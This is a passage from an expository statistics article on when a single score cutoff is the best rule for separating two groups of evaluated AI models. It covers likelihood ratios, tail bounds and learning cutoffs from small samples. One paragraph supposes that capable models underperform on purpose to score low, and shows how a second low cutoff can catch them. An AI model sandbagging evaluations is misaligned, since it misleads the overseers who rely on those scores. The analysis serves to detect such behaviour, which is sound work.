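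f₁(x)/f₀(x) = (1 + x²) / (1 + (x − 2)²).

At a score of 1, halfway between the peaks, the ratio is 1. As the score increases, the ratio rises to about 5.8 at 2.4 and then falls back towards 1, reaching 1.04 at a score of 100. As the score decreases from 1, the ratio falls to about 0.17 at −0.4 and then rises back towards 1.

With equal weights, the best rule is a single cutoff at 1, as the shifted-shape proof guarantees, and this rule is right 75% of the time. With other weights, the best rule has two cutoffs.

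| Likelihood ratio needed to flag | Scores that the best rule flags |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below −4.6 or above 0.6 |
| 1 | Above 1 |
| 2 | Between 1.35 and 6.65 |
| 5 | Between 2 and 3 |
| 6 | None |

The second cutoff matters more as the evaluator becomes stricter. If the groups are equally common and a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the required ratio is 2. The total harm per 1,000 cases is then about 361 with the best single threshold and 347 with the best rule, a modest difference. At a required ratio of 5, the best rule flags 4.5% of the negatives and catches 25% of the positives. A single threshold with the same false positive rate must be set at 7 and catches only 6.3% of the positives. That threshold clears everyone who scores between 2 and 3, where the evidence is strongest, and flags the extreme scores, where there is almost no evidence.

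Real test scores rarely have tails this heavy, and a score between 0 and 100 can't have them exactly. But occasional large errors can cause the same problem. For example, if a grading program sometimes fails and returns a huge number, most huge scores will come from failures, which may be equally common in both groups.

### Counting correct answers

For tests, the most useful case is the number of correct answers. Suppose every model in the first group answers each question correctly with chance p₀, every model in the second with a higher chance p₁, and all answers are independent. Each extra correct answer then multiplies the likelihood ratio by

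(p₁/(1 − p₁)) / (p₀/(1 − p₀)),

which is more than 1. The ratio therefore always rises with the score. With chances of 40% and 55%, each extra correct answer multiplies it by 1.83. On 100 questions, the ratio passes 1 between 47 and 48, so the best rule puts models with 48 or more correct answers in the second group. It is wrong about 6.5% of the time. The two groups in the running example have the same means, but the best rule there is wrong 14.6% of the time, because the second group's scores are more spread out.

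This also works when each model always answers some questions correctly and always fails the rest, and the evaluator draws, for example, 100 questions at random from a bank of 1,000. Lehmann covers this case with an example about counting defective items in a sample of goods. The likelihood ratio between a model that can answer more of the bank's questions and one that can answer fewer again increases with the score.

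Real questions also differ in difficulty. Grayson (1988), in *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*, showed that a single cutoff can still be the best way to use the total score. Latent trait theory assumes that each test-taker has an ability that can't be observed directly and that determines their chance of answering each question correctly. The two groups can be everyone above and everyone below some level of ability, or they can overlap in ability, as long as the chance of belonging to the positives never falls as ability rises.

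Ünlü (2007), in *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable*, gives a short proof that the total score has a monotone likelihood ratio and credits the first proof to Ghurye and Wallace in 1959. Two questions are enough to show the idea. Let a and b be a test-taker's odds of answering each one correctly (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 correct answers are then proportional to 1, a + b and ab. Dividing each by the one before gives a + b and ab/(a + b), and both increase when either a or b increases. So greater ability makes 2 correct answers more likely relative to 1, and 1 more likely relative to 0, which is the monotone likelihood ratio property. Ünlü proves the corresponding inequality for any number of questions.

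Test-takers with a higher total tend to have higher ability. Since the chance of being a positive never falls as ability rises, the share of positives among people with a given total never falls as the total rises. The best rule based on the total flags every total at which this share is large enough, so it is a single cutoff. A rule that uses the individual answers may still do better.

The assumptions are stronger than they may seem. Two test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of answering each question correctly, and getting one question right must not make either of them more likely to get another right. Ten questions about one passage violate the second condition if misreading the passage leads to wrong answers on all ten. The chance of a correct answer must also never fall as ability rises. A trick question violates this condition if it misleads people who know a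 little more often than people who know nothing.

The test must also measure only one relevant ability. If it mixes chemistry and programming, one model may be better at chemistry and another at programming, so it is unclear which has "higher ability". Ünlü's theorem still covers pairs where one model is at least as good at both. But a higher total no longer guarantees that a model is more likely to be above a given level in both, and Grayson's argument depends on that kind of guarantee. Ünlü reports that the guarantee failed in simulations only for extreme and unrealistic settings, so this may matter little in practice.

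### Populations that contain different kinds of model

Mixing different kinds of model into one population doesn't always cause problems. Suppose both populations contain some weak models with a success rate of 40% and some strong ones with a rate of 55%. Strong models make up 70% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. If r is the likelihood ratio of a score between the strong and the weak type, the ratio between the two populations is

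(0.3 + 0.7r) / (0.7 + 0.3r),

which rises whenever r does. Lehmann includes this result among his exercises, for any two types whose own likelihood ratio is monotone. The mixing does weaken the evidence, since the ratio can never exceed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, however high the score. But one threshold is still the best rule.

A single threshold may not be the best rule when one population contains models both weaker and stronger than the other population. Suppose all the negatives have a success rate of 40%, while nine tenths of the positives have a rate of 55% and the remaining tenth a rate of 25%. Some able models might score this low by underperforming on purpose. Very low scores are then also more likely to come from positives than from negatives. If the test has 100 questions, the two populations are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule flags scores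 of 28 or lower and scores of 48 or higher, and is wrong about 7.6% of the time. The best single cutoff flags only scores of 48 or higher, so it misses practically all the weak positives and is wrong about 11% of the time.

Every question in this example can satisfy Grayson's assumptions, so checking the questions alone would not reveal the problem. It comes from the groups, because the chance of being a positive falls from 100% at a success rate of 25% to zero at 40%, then returns to 100% at 55%.

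The same effect occurs in the running example, but it is milder. If answers are independent apart from differences in ability, the second group's standard deviation of 10 implies that its members' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 8.7 percentage points. Around 4% of them then have a true rate below the first group's 40%, which is why extremely low scores indicate the second group. But most of these weak members are only slightly below 40%, so their scores overlap with the first group's and a second cutoff catches hardly any of them. By contrast, the weak positives with a 25% success rate mostly score below the first group, so a second cutoff catches about four fifths of them.

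## How far apart must two single-peaked distributions be?

Few real populations have exactly the same single-peaked shape. An evaluator may know only that each population has one peak, which doesn't guarantee that one threshold is the best rule. For example, two normal curves with different standard deviations cross twice. But as their means move apart, the second crossing moves out to scores that hardly anyone gets.

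### Two bell curves of unequal width

Let one population have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the other have a mean of m and a standard deviation of 2. For two equally common normal populations, Das and Geisler (2021), in *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, write the best rule as a comparison of squared distances, each measured in that population's own standard deviations. Here, a score x goes to the wider population when

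x² − ((x − m)/2)² > 2 log 2.

The right side corrects for the wider curve being lower at its peak. Setting the two sides equal and multiplying by 4 gives 3x² + 2mx − m² − 8 log 2 = 0, which has the roots

x = (−m ± 2√(m² + 6 log 2)) / 3.

The expression under the square root is always positive, so the curves cross twice however far apart the means are. The best rule assigns scores between the two crossing points to the narrower population and all other scores to the wider one.

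We can compare cases by their separation ratio D, which is the distance between the two means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. Here D is m/3.

| Mean m | D | Cutoffs of the best rule | Error of the best single threshold | Error of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.36 and 1.36 | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| 1 | 0.33 | −1.85 and 1.18 | 32.7% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 0.67 | −2.57 and 1.24 | 23.0% | 22.7% |
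| 3 | 1 | −3.42 and 1.42 | 14.63% | 14.61% |

The last row is the test with means of 40 and 55, expressed in different units. Multiplying the row's cutoffs by 5 and adding 40 converts them to test scores of 22.9 and 47.1.

The threshold's excess error over the best rule falls much faster than its total error. Between the first row and the last, the total error falls by about two thirds, while the excess falls from 8 percentage points to less than 0.02. At m = 4, the second cutoff would prevent only about four mistakes per million cases.

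When m is large, the roots are close to m/3 and −m. A score of m/3 is m/3 standard deviations from each mean, and a score of −m is m standard deviations from each. The outer cutoff is therefore about three times as far out as the inner one, where the tails of both normal curves are much thinner. Das and Geisler show that for any two normal curves, only the inner cutoff matters once the means are far enough apart.

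How soon this happens depends on the difference in width. If one standard deviation is s times the other, the outer cutoff's distance from the means, in standard deviations, is eventually (s + 1)/(s − 1) times the inner cutoff's. This ratio is 3 for s = 2 and 1.2 for s = 10. With a tenfold difference in width and D = 1, the best single threshold is wrong 10.1% of the time and the best rule 6.0%. The gap between them is over 200 times as large as in the table's last row, at the same D. At D = 2, the two errors are 1.50% and 1.24%.

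Unequal base rates can also make the outer cutoff matter more. In *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, Zhang (2026) combines several laboratory measurements into one score and then looks for a cutoff. In a simulated example, a narrow group (mean 1.48, variance 0.43) makes up 20% of the cases, and a wide group (mean −1.56, variance 4.11) makes up the rest. Moving the cutoff from the midpoint to 0.86, the root between the means, reduced the error from 18.5% to 13.0%.

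Zhang notes that there are two roots but uses only this one. The other root is at about 2.81, and a case above it is again more likely to come from the wide group. If the scores follow normal curves with these means and variances, adding the second cutoff reduces the error from 12.7% to 11.9%. If the groups were equally common, the best second cutoff would be higher, at 3.35, and would reduce the error by only 0.3 percentage points. D is 1.13 in both cases, so a D slightly above 1 doesn't guarantee that the second cutoff is negligible.

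### At most one crossing between the peaks

The advantage of distance extends beyond normal curves. Any two single-peaked densities, like two curves of the same shape, can cross at most once between their peaks if the negatives' peak is to the left of the positives' peak, because the negatives' density is falling there and the positives' is rising.

If each density is the higher one at its own peak, the two densities cross exactly once between the peaks. Any other crossings lie to the left of both peaks or to the right of both. There can be many, because two rising curves can cross each other repeatedly.

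A threshold at the middle crossing agrees with the best rule everywhere between the peaks. To the left of the negatives' peak, its unnecessary mistakes can't outnumber the positives who score there. To the right of the positives' peak, they can't outnumber the negatives who score there. With equally common groups, this gives

excess error ≤ ½ × (share of positives below the negatives' peak + share of negatives above the positives' peak).

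For the test with means of 40 and 55, about 6.7% of the second group scores below 40 and about 0.1% of the first group scores above 55, so the excess error is at most 3.4 percentage points. The true excess is far smaller, less than 0.02 points, because most people who score below 40 still belong to the first group, and the threshold correctly assigns those scores to that group. The limit is sometimes closer to the true excess. When one population is ten times as wide as the other and D is 1, the limit is 6.8 points and the true excess is 4.1.

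The condition that each density be the higher one at its own peak can fail. In the table's second row, the wider population peaks at 1, where its density is 0.20 and the narrower population's is 0.24. The densities cross at −1.85 and 1.18, both outside the interval between the means, so looking for the cutoff only between the means, as Zhang does, would miss both crossings.

### From separated means to separated peaks

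Evaluators usually know the means of their scores better than the peaks. A skewed population's mean can be quite far from its peak, but the distance is limited.

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, make use of a 1938 result by Khintchine. Any single-peaked score X can be written as

X = ν + U·W,

where ν is the mode, U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and W is another random quantity independent of U. One way to picture this is to build the density from flat blocks of different lengths, each with one end at the mode.

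The mean of X is then E[W]/2 away from the mode, where E stands for the average. The variance of X is E[W²]/3 − E[W]²/4. Since E[W²] is at least E[W]², the variance is at least E[W]²/12, which is a third of the squared distance between the mean and the mode. The mode is therefore at most √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations from the mean. A flat density with its mode at one end reaches this limit.

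If D is greater than √3, the peaks must be in the same order as the means, because they can't meet even if each lies as far towards the other as possible. If both populations are symmetric, any difference between the means is enough, because each mean is also a mode.

Each density must also be the higher one at its own peak, and a large enough D guarantees this too. Suppose the negatives' density has height h at a distance δ to the right of its peak. The density is then at least h everywhere between the peak and that point, so this stretch adds at least hδ³/3 to the mean squared distance from the peak. That mean squared distance is at most 4σ₀², where σ₀ is the negatives' standard deviation, because the variance contributes σ₀² and the squared gap between mean and mode contributes at most 3σ₀². So h is at most 12σ₀²/δ³.

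The positives' density must have a peak height of at least 1/(σ₁√12), where σ₁ is the positives' standard deviation. A flat density has exactly this height. The peaks of the two densities are at least (D − √3)(σ₀ + σ₁) apart. Combining the two limits shows that the positives' density is higher than the negatives' at the positives' peak whenever D exceeds about 3.6. The same calculation works with the populations exchanged.

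That requirement is demanding because it must cover every pair of single-peaked shapes. The normal curves in the table already meet the condition at D = 0.67.

### Limits on the error when the shapes are unknown

A threshold's excess error counts only its unnecessary mistakes, so it can't exceed the total error. Any upper limit on the total error therefore also limits the excess error, and the means and standard deviations of the two distributions are enough to calculate such a limit.

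Devroye and colleagues put the cutoff the same number of standard deviations, D, from each mean. For the test with means of 40 and 55 and standard deviations of 5 and 10, D is 1 and the cutoff is 45, which is one standard deviation above the lower mean and one below the higher mean.

Cantelli's inequality limits the fraction of a population that can lie at least D standard deviations from its mean in one direction to 1/(1 + D²). To prove this, let Z be a score's distance from the mean in that direction, in standard deviations. If Z is at least D, then (1 + DZ)/(1 + D²) is at least 1, and so is its square. Since the square is never negative, the chance that Z is at least D can't exceed the square's average value. Z has mean 0 and variance 1, so that average is (1 + D²)/(1 + D²)², or 1/(1 + D²).

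Both the false positive rate and the share of missed positives are therefore at most 1/(1 + D²). The overall error is an average of these two rates, weighted by the base rate, so the same limit applies to it at any base rate.

When the two populations are equally common, the limit falls by half, to 1/(2(1 + D²)). Devroye and colleagues attribute this to a 1971 proof by Chernoff, and they credit Becker with pointing out in 1968 that no smaller limit is possible. An example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. To reach Cantelli's limit, a population must have a share 1/(1 + D²) of its members exactly at the cutoff and all the others at a single score on the far side of its mean from the cutoff. If both populations have this shape, some negatives and some positives are tied at the cutoff. Moving the threshold slightly to one side misclassifies only the tied negatives or only the tied positives,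 so the error is half of 1/(1 + D²).

No rule based on the score can do better in that example, because the negatives and positives at the cutoff have the same score. A single threshold can therefore have the worst total error for a given D and still match the best rule.

Knowing that both populations are single-peaked improves the limit further. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, traces the idea to Gauss, who proved in 1821 that few members of a single-peaked population can be far from the peak. In 1980 and 1983, Vysochanskiĭ and Petunin extended the result to distances from any point α. If ρ² is the mean squared distance from α, the share of the population at least r away from α is at most

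4ρ²/(9r²), provided that r² is at least 8ρ²/3.

If α is the mean and r is three standard deviations, this share is at most 4/81, just under 5%. Without the assumption of a single peak, the limit is 1/9, about 11%.

For a cutoff on one side, it is better to put α slightly on the other side of the mean, at a distance of 1/D standard deviations. In units of the population's standard deviation, ρ² is then 1 + 1/D², and the distance from α to the cutoff is D + 1/D. The ratio ρ²/r² simplifies to 1/(1 + D²), so the limit on each error rate becomes

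4/(9(1 + D²)), once D² is at least 5/3.

That means D must be at least about 1.29. Ion and colleagues list the same one-sided bound and show that it is sharp. At D = 2, a population reaches it if about 73% of its members get the same score and the other 27% are spread evenly above that score, with a third of that 27% past the cutoff. A test that is too hard for most models could produce a similar distribution, with a large group at zero and a long tail of higher scores.

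The table compares limits on the total error of a single threshold. Its last column gives the separation needed to guarantee an error of at most 1%.

| What the evaluator knows | D = 2 | D = 3 | D needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means and standard deviations, any base rate | 20% | 10% | 9.95 |
| Means and standard deviations, equally common groups | 10% | 5% | 7 |
| Both populations also single-peaked, any base rate | 8.9% | 4.4% | 6.6 |
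| Both populations normal, any base rate | 2.3% | 0.13% | 2.33 |

If the groups are equally common, assuming a single peak lowers the limit only from 10% to 8.9% at D = 2. Knowing how thin the tails are helps much more. At D = 1, the general limits are 50% for any base rate and 25% for equally common groups, but the best threshold in the test with means of 40 and 55 is wrong only 14.6% of the time.

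When positives are rare, a guarantee about the overall error is not very useful, since flagging no one may have a lower error than the one guaranteed. The separate limits on the two error rates are still informative, because flagging no one misses every positive.

For normal populations, the last row follows from placing the cutoff D standard deviations from each mean, using each population's own standard deviation. This misclassifies a share Φ(−D) of each group and classifies Φ(D) correctly, which is the equal-spread formula Φ(d/2) with d replaced by 2D. Das and Geisler find that 2D, the gap between the means divided by the average standard deviation, describes the best achievable separation well when normal curves are far apart. They show that dividing instead by the square root of the average variance, as many people do, understates the separation, by nearly 30% when one population is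 much wider than the other.

Means and standard deviations also give a lower bound on the AUC. Ion and colleagues consider two populations with standard deviations of 1 and means 2√6, or about 4.9, apart. If both are normal, the AUC is 0.9997. If they are only single-peaked, and at least one is log-concave, the AUC is still at least 0.966, whereas an earlier paper had guaranteed only 0.5. Log-concavity ensures that the difference between the scores of a randomly chosen positive and a randomly chosen negative has a single-peaked distribution.

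Such guarantees are weak when the populations are closer together. The test with means of 40 and 55 has an actual AUC of 0.91, but Zhang's formulas give a minimum of 0.59 if the scores are single-peaked and 0.80 if they are also symmetric.

### A strict limit can reveal a large loss

A threshold with almost no excess error overall can still be a poor choice when false positives must be very rare, as is often the case for detectors in use.

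Suppose the evaluator in the running example wants to flag the lower group, which has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. The higher group, with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, is now the negatives, and the evaluator may wrongly flag only 1% of it. With a single threshold, the evaluator must flag scores below 31.7, which catches 4.9% of the lower group. Flagging scores between 34.1 and 35.9 instead catches 9.0% of the lower group and still wrongly flags 1% of the higher group.

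The interval works better because a score of 35 is the strongest evidence for the lower group, and scores further down are weaker evidence. A single threshold that flags 35 must also flag every lower score, and those scores use up the false positives that the evaluator allows.

| Limit on false positives | Single threshold flags | Lower group caught | Best interval flags | Lower group caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
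| 5% | Below 38.6 | 38.6% | 30.7 to 39.3 | 40.8% |
| 1% | Below 31.7 | 4.9% | 34.1 to 35.9 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | Below 24.1 | 0.07% | 34.9 to 35.1 | 0.9% |

At a limit of 5%, the threshold catches nearly as many of the lower group as the best interval does, but at 0.1% the interval catches about twelve times as many. Neither rule works well at the stricter limits, since even the interval misses more than nine tenths of the lower group. With whole-number scores, an interval from 34.1 to 35.9 contains only the score 35, so the evaluator would have to flag that score and choose at random among models with 34 or 36 to reach the 1% limit. It would also be hard to explain why a model that scores 35 is more suspicious than one that scores 30.

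The loss depends on which group the evaluator wants to flag. If it is the higher group, a threshold of 51.6 catches 63% of that group while wrongly flagging 1% of the lower group. Adding a second cutoff at the bottom of the scale would catch only about 0.01 percentage points more, because very high scores are overwhelming evidence for the wider population.

Greater separation removes most of the problem here too. If the higher group had a mean of 70, D would be 2, and a threshold at 46.7 would catch 91% of the lower group while wrongly flagging 1% of the higher group. No other rule based on the score would do noticeably better.

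### A significant difference can leave D near zero

Researchers often report that two groups differ "significantly", meaning that a difference as large as the one they observed would be unlikely if the population means were equal. In the lie-detection experiment that Franz and von Luxburg reanalysed, the difference was significant although D was only 0.015.

This is possible because a significance test compares averages, and averages vary much less than single measurements. There were 66 participants, each with about 180 trials in which the word matched the hidden picture and about 180 in which it didn't. Single reaction times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds, so Franz and von Luxburg calculate that the difference between the two averages should have a standard error of roughly

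146.5 × √2 / √(180 × 66) = 1.9 milliseconds.

The actual standard error was 2.0 milliseconds, so the difference of 4.4 milliseconds was a little more than two standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.03. Ten times as many trials would have reduced the standard error to about 0.6 milliseconds and made the same difference far more convincing. But a single reaction time would have been no easier to classify, because the two distributions would overlap just as much.

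Franz and von Luxburg also tried a method that makes no assumption about the distributions. They chose the best cutoff on a random half of each participant's trials and tested it on the other half. Over ten repetitions, these cutoffs were right 49.3% of the time. Participants who judged the suspects consciously were right 49.6% of the time, so the reaction times gave no evidence of a more accurate unconscious ability.

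An effect size can mislead in the same way if it uses the wrong standard deviation. The original study reported a Cohen's d (a difference in means divided by a standard deviation) of 0.27, which measured how consistently the effect appeared across the 66 participants. For single trials, the average d was 0.03. Even a d of 0.27 between two equal normal curves would give an accuracy of only about 55%.

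A well-known 1998 study by Dehaene and colleagues used the same reasoning. They reported that hidden numbers affected how quickly people responded to visible ones, and concluded that people had unconsciously categorised the hidden numbers as larger or smaller than 5. When people tried to categorise the hidden numbers directly, they were right 52.6% and 54% of the time in two tasks. Franz and von Luxburg estimated from the published histogram of reaction times that a classifier would be right about 55% of the time. They call this estimate very rough because they didn't have the original data, but it gives little reason to believe that unconscious categorisation was much more accurate than the direct judgements.

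Averaging can make a tiny difference useful if the evaluator knows that all the averaged scores come from the same population. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single score, so D becomes √n times larger. Raising D from 0.015 to 2 in the lie-detection experiment would take about 18,000 trials of the same kind.

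## Which rule does better when there are few scored examples?

The calculations so far have assumed that the score distributions are known. An evaluator usually has to learn the rule from a limited set of scored examples, such as 50 models known to come from each group. For a threshold rule, the evaluator has to learn the cutoff and which side of it to flag. The optimal rule depends on the likelihood ratio at every score, so the evaluator has to estimate both groups' densities, or at least find every score at which they cross.

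### Finding a cutoff by counting

Stoller's method needs only sorting and counting. Suppose five models from the first group score 33, 38, 41, 44 and 49, and five from the second score 42, 47, 52, 58 and 66. A cutoff below 33 flags all ten models and makes five mistakes. Raising the cutoff past a first-group score removes one mistake, and raising it past a second-group score adds one, so the mistake counts are 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The evaluator picks a cutoff with the lowest count. If it isn't clear which group scores higher, the evaluator also tries flagging the scores below each cutoff.

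Here the cutoffs 41.5, 45.5 and 50.5 tie at two mistakes each. If the groups follow the normal curves with means of 40 and 55, their true error rates are 23.5%, 15.3% and 17.2%, but ten examples are too few to tell the cutoffs apart.

Devroye and colleagues prove that this method works for any two populations. If the evaluator draws n examples at random from the mixed population, the chosen cutoff's expected error exceeds that of the best possible cutoff by at most

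√(2 log(4e)/n).

To prove this, let G be the largest gap, over all cutoffs, between the error rate in the sample and the true error rate. The chosen cutoff's true error is at most G above its sample error. Its sample error is no higher than the sample error of the best cutoff, the one with the lowest true error. The best cutoff's sample error is in turn at most G above its true error, so the chosen cutoff's true error is at most 2G above the best cutoff's. G is probably small because of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's cumulative distribution is likely to differ from the true one. The inequality covers every cutoff at once and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

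| Examples n | Guaranteed limit on the expected loss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 21.8 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 6.9 points |
| 10,000 | 2.2 points |

At n = 100 the guarantee is almost useless. In the example with means of 40 and 55, it only limits the expected error to below about 36%, while the best cutoff is wrong 14.6% of the time. The actual increase over the best cutoff's error is far smaller, a little under 1 percentage point for 100 examples and about 0.2 points for 1,000, according to a large-sample approximation. The guarantee is loose because it has to hold for every pair of populations, including much less convenient ones.

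### The cutoff's position is harder to learn than its error

The three tied cutoffs lie as much as nine points apart, and this kind of uncertainty shrinks slowly as the number of scored examples, n, grows. Merkl and Mohammadi (2007), in *Optimal Third Root Asymptotic Bounds in the Statistical Estimation of Thresholds*, studied smooth densities that cross once, at an angle. In that case, the typical distance between the estimated cutoff and the true crossing shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so the evaluator needs eight times as many examples to halve it. Halving the error of an estimated average takes only four times as many.

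The cube root comes from the shape of the error curve, which is flat at its lowest point. Moving the cutoff a small distance h from the best position raises the true error by an amount proportional to h². The evaluator can detect this increase only from the examples that score between the two positions, and their share fluctuates randomly by an amount proportional to √(h/n). The two quantities are about equal when h is proportional to n^(−1/3), and at smaller distances the noise hides the increase in error.

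The same flatness means that a misplaced cutoff adds little error. The excess error is proportional to h², so it shrinks like n^(−2/3), and eight times as many examples cut it to a quarter. In the running example, the estimated cutoff has a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 questions with 100 examples and 0.8 with 1,000. Two evaluators with 100 examples each could easily choose cutoffs three questions apart and have almost the same error rate. The difference between their cutoffs therefore means little, though they would classify a model that scores between them differently.

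Merkl and Mohammadi prove that no method achieves a faster rate for all densities of this kind. Their method improves on counting by a constant factor. It finds an approximate cutoff, fits straight lines to the two densities near it, and moves the cutoff to where the lines cross.

Stronger assumptions help more. An evaluator who assumes equally common normal populations with equal spread can put the cutoff at the midpoint between the means, which takes only two averages to estimate. The spreads are unequal in the running example, but the midpoint, 47.5, is so close to the true crossing at 47.1 that using it lowers accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. With 50 examples from each group, the estimated midpoint has a standard deviation of about 0.8 questions, less than half that of the cutoff found by counting. The midpoint therefore does better here even though the equal-spread assumption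 is wrong. But it can fail badly if a few positives score extremely high, because they pull up the positives' average and may move the midpoint above most of the other positives.

### Learning two densities

The usual way to estimate a density without assuming its shape is to replace each example with a small bump and average the bumps. The evaluator estimates both populations' densities this way, multiplies each by its population's base rate, and assigns every score to the population with the higher curve. If the bandwidth, which is the width of the bumps, is too small, the curves are jagged and cross in many accidental places, and if it is too large, peaks flatten and valleys fill in.

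Hall and Kang (2005), in *Bandwidth Choice for Nonparametric Classification*, worked out which bandwidth gives the fewest mistakes. For smooth densities, only the accuracy of the two estimates at the crossings matters much, because elsewhere even a poor estimate usually picks the right population. At a crossing, blurring shifts each curve by an amount proportional to h², where h is now the bandwidth, and random variation adds a squared error proportional to 1/(nh). The excess error depends on the squared total, so it behaves like

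h⁴ + 1/(nh),

apart from constants. The best h is then proportional to n^(−1/5), and the excess error shrinks like n^(−4/5).

If the densities cross only once, much wider bumps can be better. Blurring lowers a density where it curves downwards and raises it where it curves upwards. When both densities curve the same way at the crossing, the evaluator can choose the two bandwidths so that both curves shift by the same amount and the crossing stays where it is. The h⁴ above becomes h⁸, the best bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/9), and the excess error shrinks like n^(−8/9). With several crossings, a pair of bandwidths that protects one crossing will usually move another, so the narrower bumps are better again. (Hall and Kang tested an exception, a normal and a Cauchy density with the same centre, whose two crossings are mirror images.)

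The running example doesn't get the faster rate even at its main crossing. At 47.1 the first group's density curves upwards and the second group's density curves downwards, so blurring pushes the estimated crossing up. Normal bumps with a standard deviation of 3 would move it to about 47.5, which is harmless in this case.

Hall and Kang show that choosing the bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation, which classifies each example using the others and keeps the bandwidth that makes the fewest mistakes, performs poorly. The result depends on the few scores where the two densities cross, and not many examples score near them. Hall and Kang recommend drawing artificial samples from a heavily smoothed version of the data and choosing the bandwidths that do best on those.

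In theory, density estimation converges faster than counting. Hall and Kang give Stoller's rule the rate in the general guarantee, n^(−1/2), but with one crossing and densities as smooth as theirs, it achieves n^(−2/3). This is still slower than the n^(−4/5) of density estimation. Merkl and Mohammadi prove a lower limit that doesn't rule out the faster rate, because they assume less smoothness. However, these rates describe large samples, and we can infer little from them about what happens with 50 examples from each group.

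With so few examples, the better rule depends on how much a second cutoff would help and whether there is enough data to locate it. In the running example, the optimal rule's second cutoff would help very little. Only about one model in 1,500 from the second group scores below it, so 50 examples have about a 3% chance of including such a model. Counting is clearly better here, because an evaluator who estimates both densities has almost no chance of learning this cutoff and a fair chance of adding spurious ones.

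The optimal classifier does better, even with few scored examples, when two normal populations have the same mean but one has ten times the standard deviation of the other. The best single threshold misclassifies 30% of examples and the optimal classifier 10%. If the evaluator placed both of the classifier's cutoffs 20% too far from the mean, or 20% too close, its error would still be only about 11%. A few dozen scored examples are enough to place the cutoffs that accurately.

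Fitting a normal curve to each group is a compromise, since it requires only two averages and two standard deviations. Schroeder (2018), in *On an Exact and Nonparametric Test for the Separability of Two Classes*, compared this method with counting in simulations with 50 examples per group. The task was to pick 1,000 informative variables out of 100,000, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well each method would classify new cases. Fitting two normal curves did best when the groups were normal with very different spreads. Outliers hurt counting least, and skew didn't affect it at all.

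### The excess error may be impossible to estimate

The threshold loses half the difference between TV and KS, and estimating that loss from the examples would be useful. The KS part is easy to estimate. With 1,000 examples from each population, the KS distance between the samples is within 0.094 of the true one with at least 95% confidence, for any two populations. This gives the best threshold's error to within 4.7 percentage points.

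If scores are continuous, the total variation (TV) distance between the two samples is always 1, even if the populations are identical. This is because no two examples have exactly the same score, so the set of the positives' observed scores contains every positive example and no negative ones.

Smoothing the samples avoids this absurd answer, but no method can work for all populations. To see why, we can divide the scale into a million pairs of tiny neighbouring cells and compare two cases. In the first, both populations spread evenly over the whole scale, so TV is 0. In the second, a coin toss for each pair gives one cell to the positives and the other to the negatives, so TV is 1. If we draw 100 examples from each population, there is about a 98% chance in either case that all 200 land in different pairs. Each example is then equally likely to be in either cell of its pair, so no method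 can tell from the data which case produced it.

KS is practically zero in both worlds, so the best threshold is no better than a coin toss. The best rule is no better than that in one world, but is 50 percentage points more accurate in the other. More data would help with a million pairs, but for any sample size there is a finer division for which the sample is too small.

An evaluator therefore needs some assumption to put a number on the excess error. Assuming that both populations have a single peak excludes the second world, since its densities have about a million peaks. Assuming a specific numerical limit on how quickly the densities can rise and fall also works, but assuming only that they are smooth isn't enough. Hall and Kang cite proofs that any classifier can approach the optimal error arbitrarily slowly, even when the densities are smooth.

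A test with 101 possible scores is easier, because a large enough sample shows how common each score is. But small samples exaggerate TV distance there too. The TV distance between two samples of 100 scores from the same population, one with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, averages more than 0.25.

### The best cutoff looks better than it is

The same exaggeration occurs, in milder form, in KS and in the accuracy of any cutoff that an evaluator chooses and scores on the same examples. If the two populations are identical, every cutoff is right half the time, but the counting method will still find one that happens to do well in the sample.

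| Examples from each population | Average apparent accuracy of the best cutoff |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 50 | 59% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 52% |

These figures use a large-sample approximation, which is slightly too high for small samples. The exact average for 10 and 10 is 67%.

The probability that some cutoff does well by chance can be computed exactly, because only the order of the scores matters. If the populations are identical, all 184,756 orderings of ten positives and ten negatives are equally likely, so the probability is the fraction of orderings in which some cutoff makes few enough mistakes. The best cutoff appears at least 75% accurate in 17% of orderings, at least 80% accurate in 5.2%, and at least 85% accurate in 1.2%. A cutoff that gets 16 out of 20 right is therefore only borderline evidence that the score carries any information.

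Schroeder turned this counting into a general test, which also works when one kind of error is worse than the other or the base rates differ. With 30 examples of each kind there are more than 10^17 arrangements, too many to list, so a recursive algorithm counts them in groups. Schroeder wrongly claims that the lowest error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the best threshold's true error. The sample error of a cutoff fixed in advance is unbiased, but the lowest of many such errors is too low on average. With 10 examples from each of two identical populations, the lowest sample error averages 33%, while the true error is 50%.

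Readers of published studies face the same problem, because a paper may report only the numbers of true and false positives and negatives at one cutoff, without saying how the cutoff was chosen. *A Generalization of the One-Sided Two-Sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov Statistic for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (Gail and Green, 1976) shows how to allow for the worst case, in which the cutoff was chosen because it made the fewest mistakes on the study's data. The reader adds up the mistakes and calculates how often the best of all cutoffs would make that few or fewer if the test were worthless.

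Suppose a study of ten patients and ten healthy people reports three missed patients and two false alarms. If the authors fixed the cutoff beforehand, a one-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 3.5%. If they may have chosen it after seeing the results, the corrected p-value is 8.4%. The correction is safe in either case, since a cutoff that the authors didn't optimize is less likely to do this well by luck.

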